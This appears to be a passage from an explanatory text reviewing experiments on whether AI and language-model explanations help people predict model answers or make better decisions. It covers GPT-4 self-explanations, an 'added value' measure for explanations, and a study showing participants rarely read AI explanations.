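Language models explain their answers in sentences that sound much like a person's reasons, which makes the explanations plausible but not necessarily faithful. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether such explanations are useful anyway. They gave 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question, the answer from GPT-4 (a model from 2023), and a slightly different follow-up question. A follow-up might change "Do all birds fly?" to "Do some birds fly?" The volunteers predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, first without and then with its explanation of the original answer.

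The explanations raised the volunteers' average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Hong and Roth call this a modest gain and do not report a significance test. As a rough guide, two independent sets of 700 predictions would often differ by 2 or 3 points by chance. Some of the added confidence may also come from considering the same question a second time.

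The volunteers' comments show when an explanation helped. One explanation mentioned a national programme that provides free or cheaper school lunches to eligible students, and a volunteer used this to answer a follow-up question about whether students are guaranteed lunch at school. Other explanations were convincing but irrelevant. After reading a comparison of mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, one volunteer changed a correct prediction about police officers to a wrong one.

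Language models that did the same task gained far more from the explanations than people did. A weaker model's accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15, averaged over several sets of questions and explanations. The model's predictions matched people's on only about 60 per cent of the questions that both had answered. Researchers therefore can't use a language model's improvement as a substitute for testing people. Newer models may produce more useful explanations than GPT-4 did, but that also needs to be tested with people.

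### Repeating what people already know

An explanation that closely matches a person's focus may fail to help simply because the person has already used the same details. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, offer a way to measure this. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who makes the best possible use of whatever information is available. The explanation's added value is

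R(people's answers and the explanation) − R(people's answers),

where R is the average score of the ideal decision-maker who sees only the items in brackets, and people give their answers before seeing the explanation.

In a hypothetical set of 100 grids like the invented one, 50 are unsolvable. People spot and correctly mark the barrier in 30 of these and call the other 70 grids solvable, so they are right about 80. One program marks exactly the same barriers. Its overlap with people is perfect, but its added value is zero because the ideal decision-maker is still right about 80 grids. A second program also marks the barriers in 15 of the 20 unsolvable grids that people missed. The ideal decision-maker is now right about 95 grids, so the program's added value is 0.15, although its overlap with people is lower because it marks cells in 15 grids where they marked none.

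People's answers are a better starting point for this calculation than the details they mark. Because of implicit abstraction, people may use details they do not mark, and a program that pointed these out would seem informative without telling them anything new.

Guo and colleagues also prove that no explanation can help an ideal decision-maker who already has the full case and the machine's prediction, because the explanation is computed from those two things and adds no information. Explanations are useful only because people overlook things or fail to draw the right conclusions from what they see.

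The team reanalysed two earlier experiments to see whether added value accounts for the results. In the first, people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative. People can do this well without help, and nearly all the explanations had an added value close to zero. The explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. In the second experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, which they did badly without help. The explanations had added value in this task, and highlighting the words that had influenced the machine raised accuracy by 10 percentage points.

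However, highlighting random words in the hotel reviews raised accuracy by 7 points, and the two figures' margins of error overlap. Much of the improvement may therefore have had little to do with which words were highlighted.

The first result seems more typical. Guo and colleagues cite an analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions. About half of the studies provided explanations, which did not significantly improve the decisions.

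### Explanations that people barely read

Many people do not take in the explanation, although the framework assumes they do. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a prediction, saw the AI's prediction, and then gave their final answer. Most also saw an explanation, which was highlighted data, a bar chart or a text.

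In one of the explanations shown to some participants, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong option. Of those participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87 per cent missed the instruction. Participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation in 44.8 per cent of cases.

The hidden instruction may make people look more careless than they were. It appeared in the easiest task, where everyone's first answer was correct and the AI agreed, so they had little reason to read on. Over the whole study, participants spent about half as long on their final answer when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. An explanation that repeats someone's own reasons will often accompany an answer they already gave, which is when they are least likely to read it.

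Seeing the AI's prediction raised participants' accuracy from 65.5 to 72.3 per cent. They could have done just as well by always accepting the prediction, since the AI was right about 73 per cent of the time. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer in 48 per cent of the cases where it was right and 34 per cent of those where it was wrong. Text explanations were especially persuasive for people with no experience of AI. They switched 77 per cent of the time when the AI was right and 73 per cent when it was wrong, so the explanations hardly helped them tell good advice from bad.

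Spillner and colleagues ask whether people respond to the content of an explanation or just to its presence. Researchers could help answer this by giving one group the machine's real explanation and another group a placebo, which would be equally long and human-looking but have the wrong details, like the random highlights used for the hotel reviews. If both groups made equally good decisions, the details of the explanation would not be what helped them.
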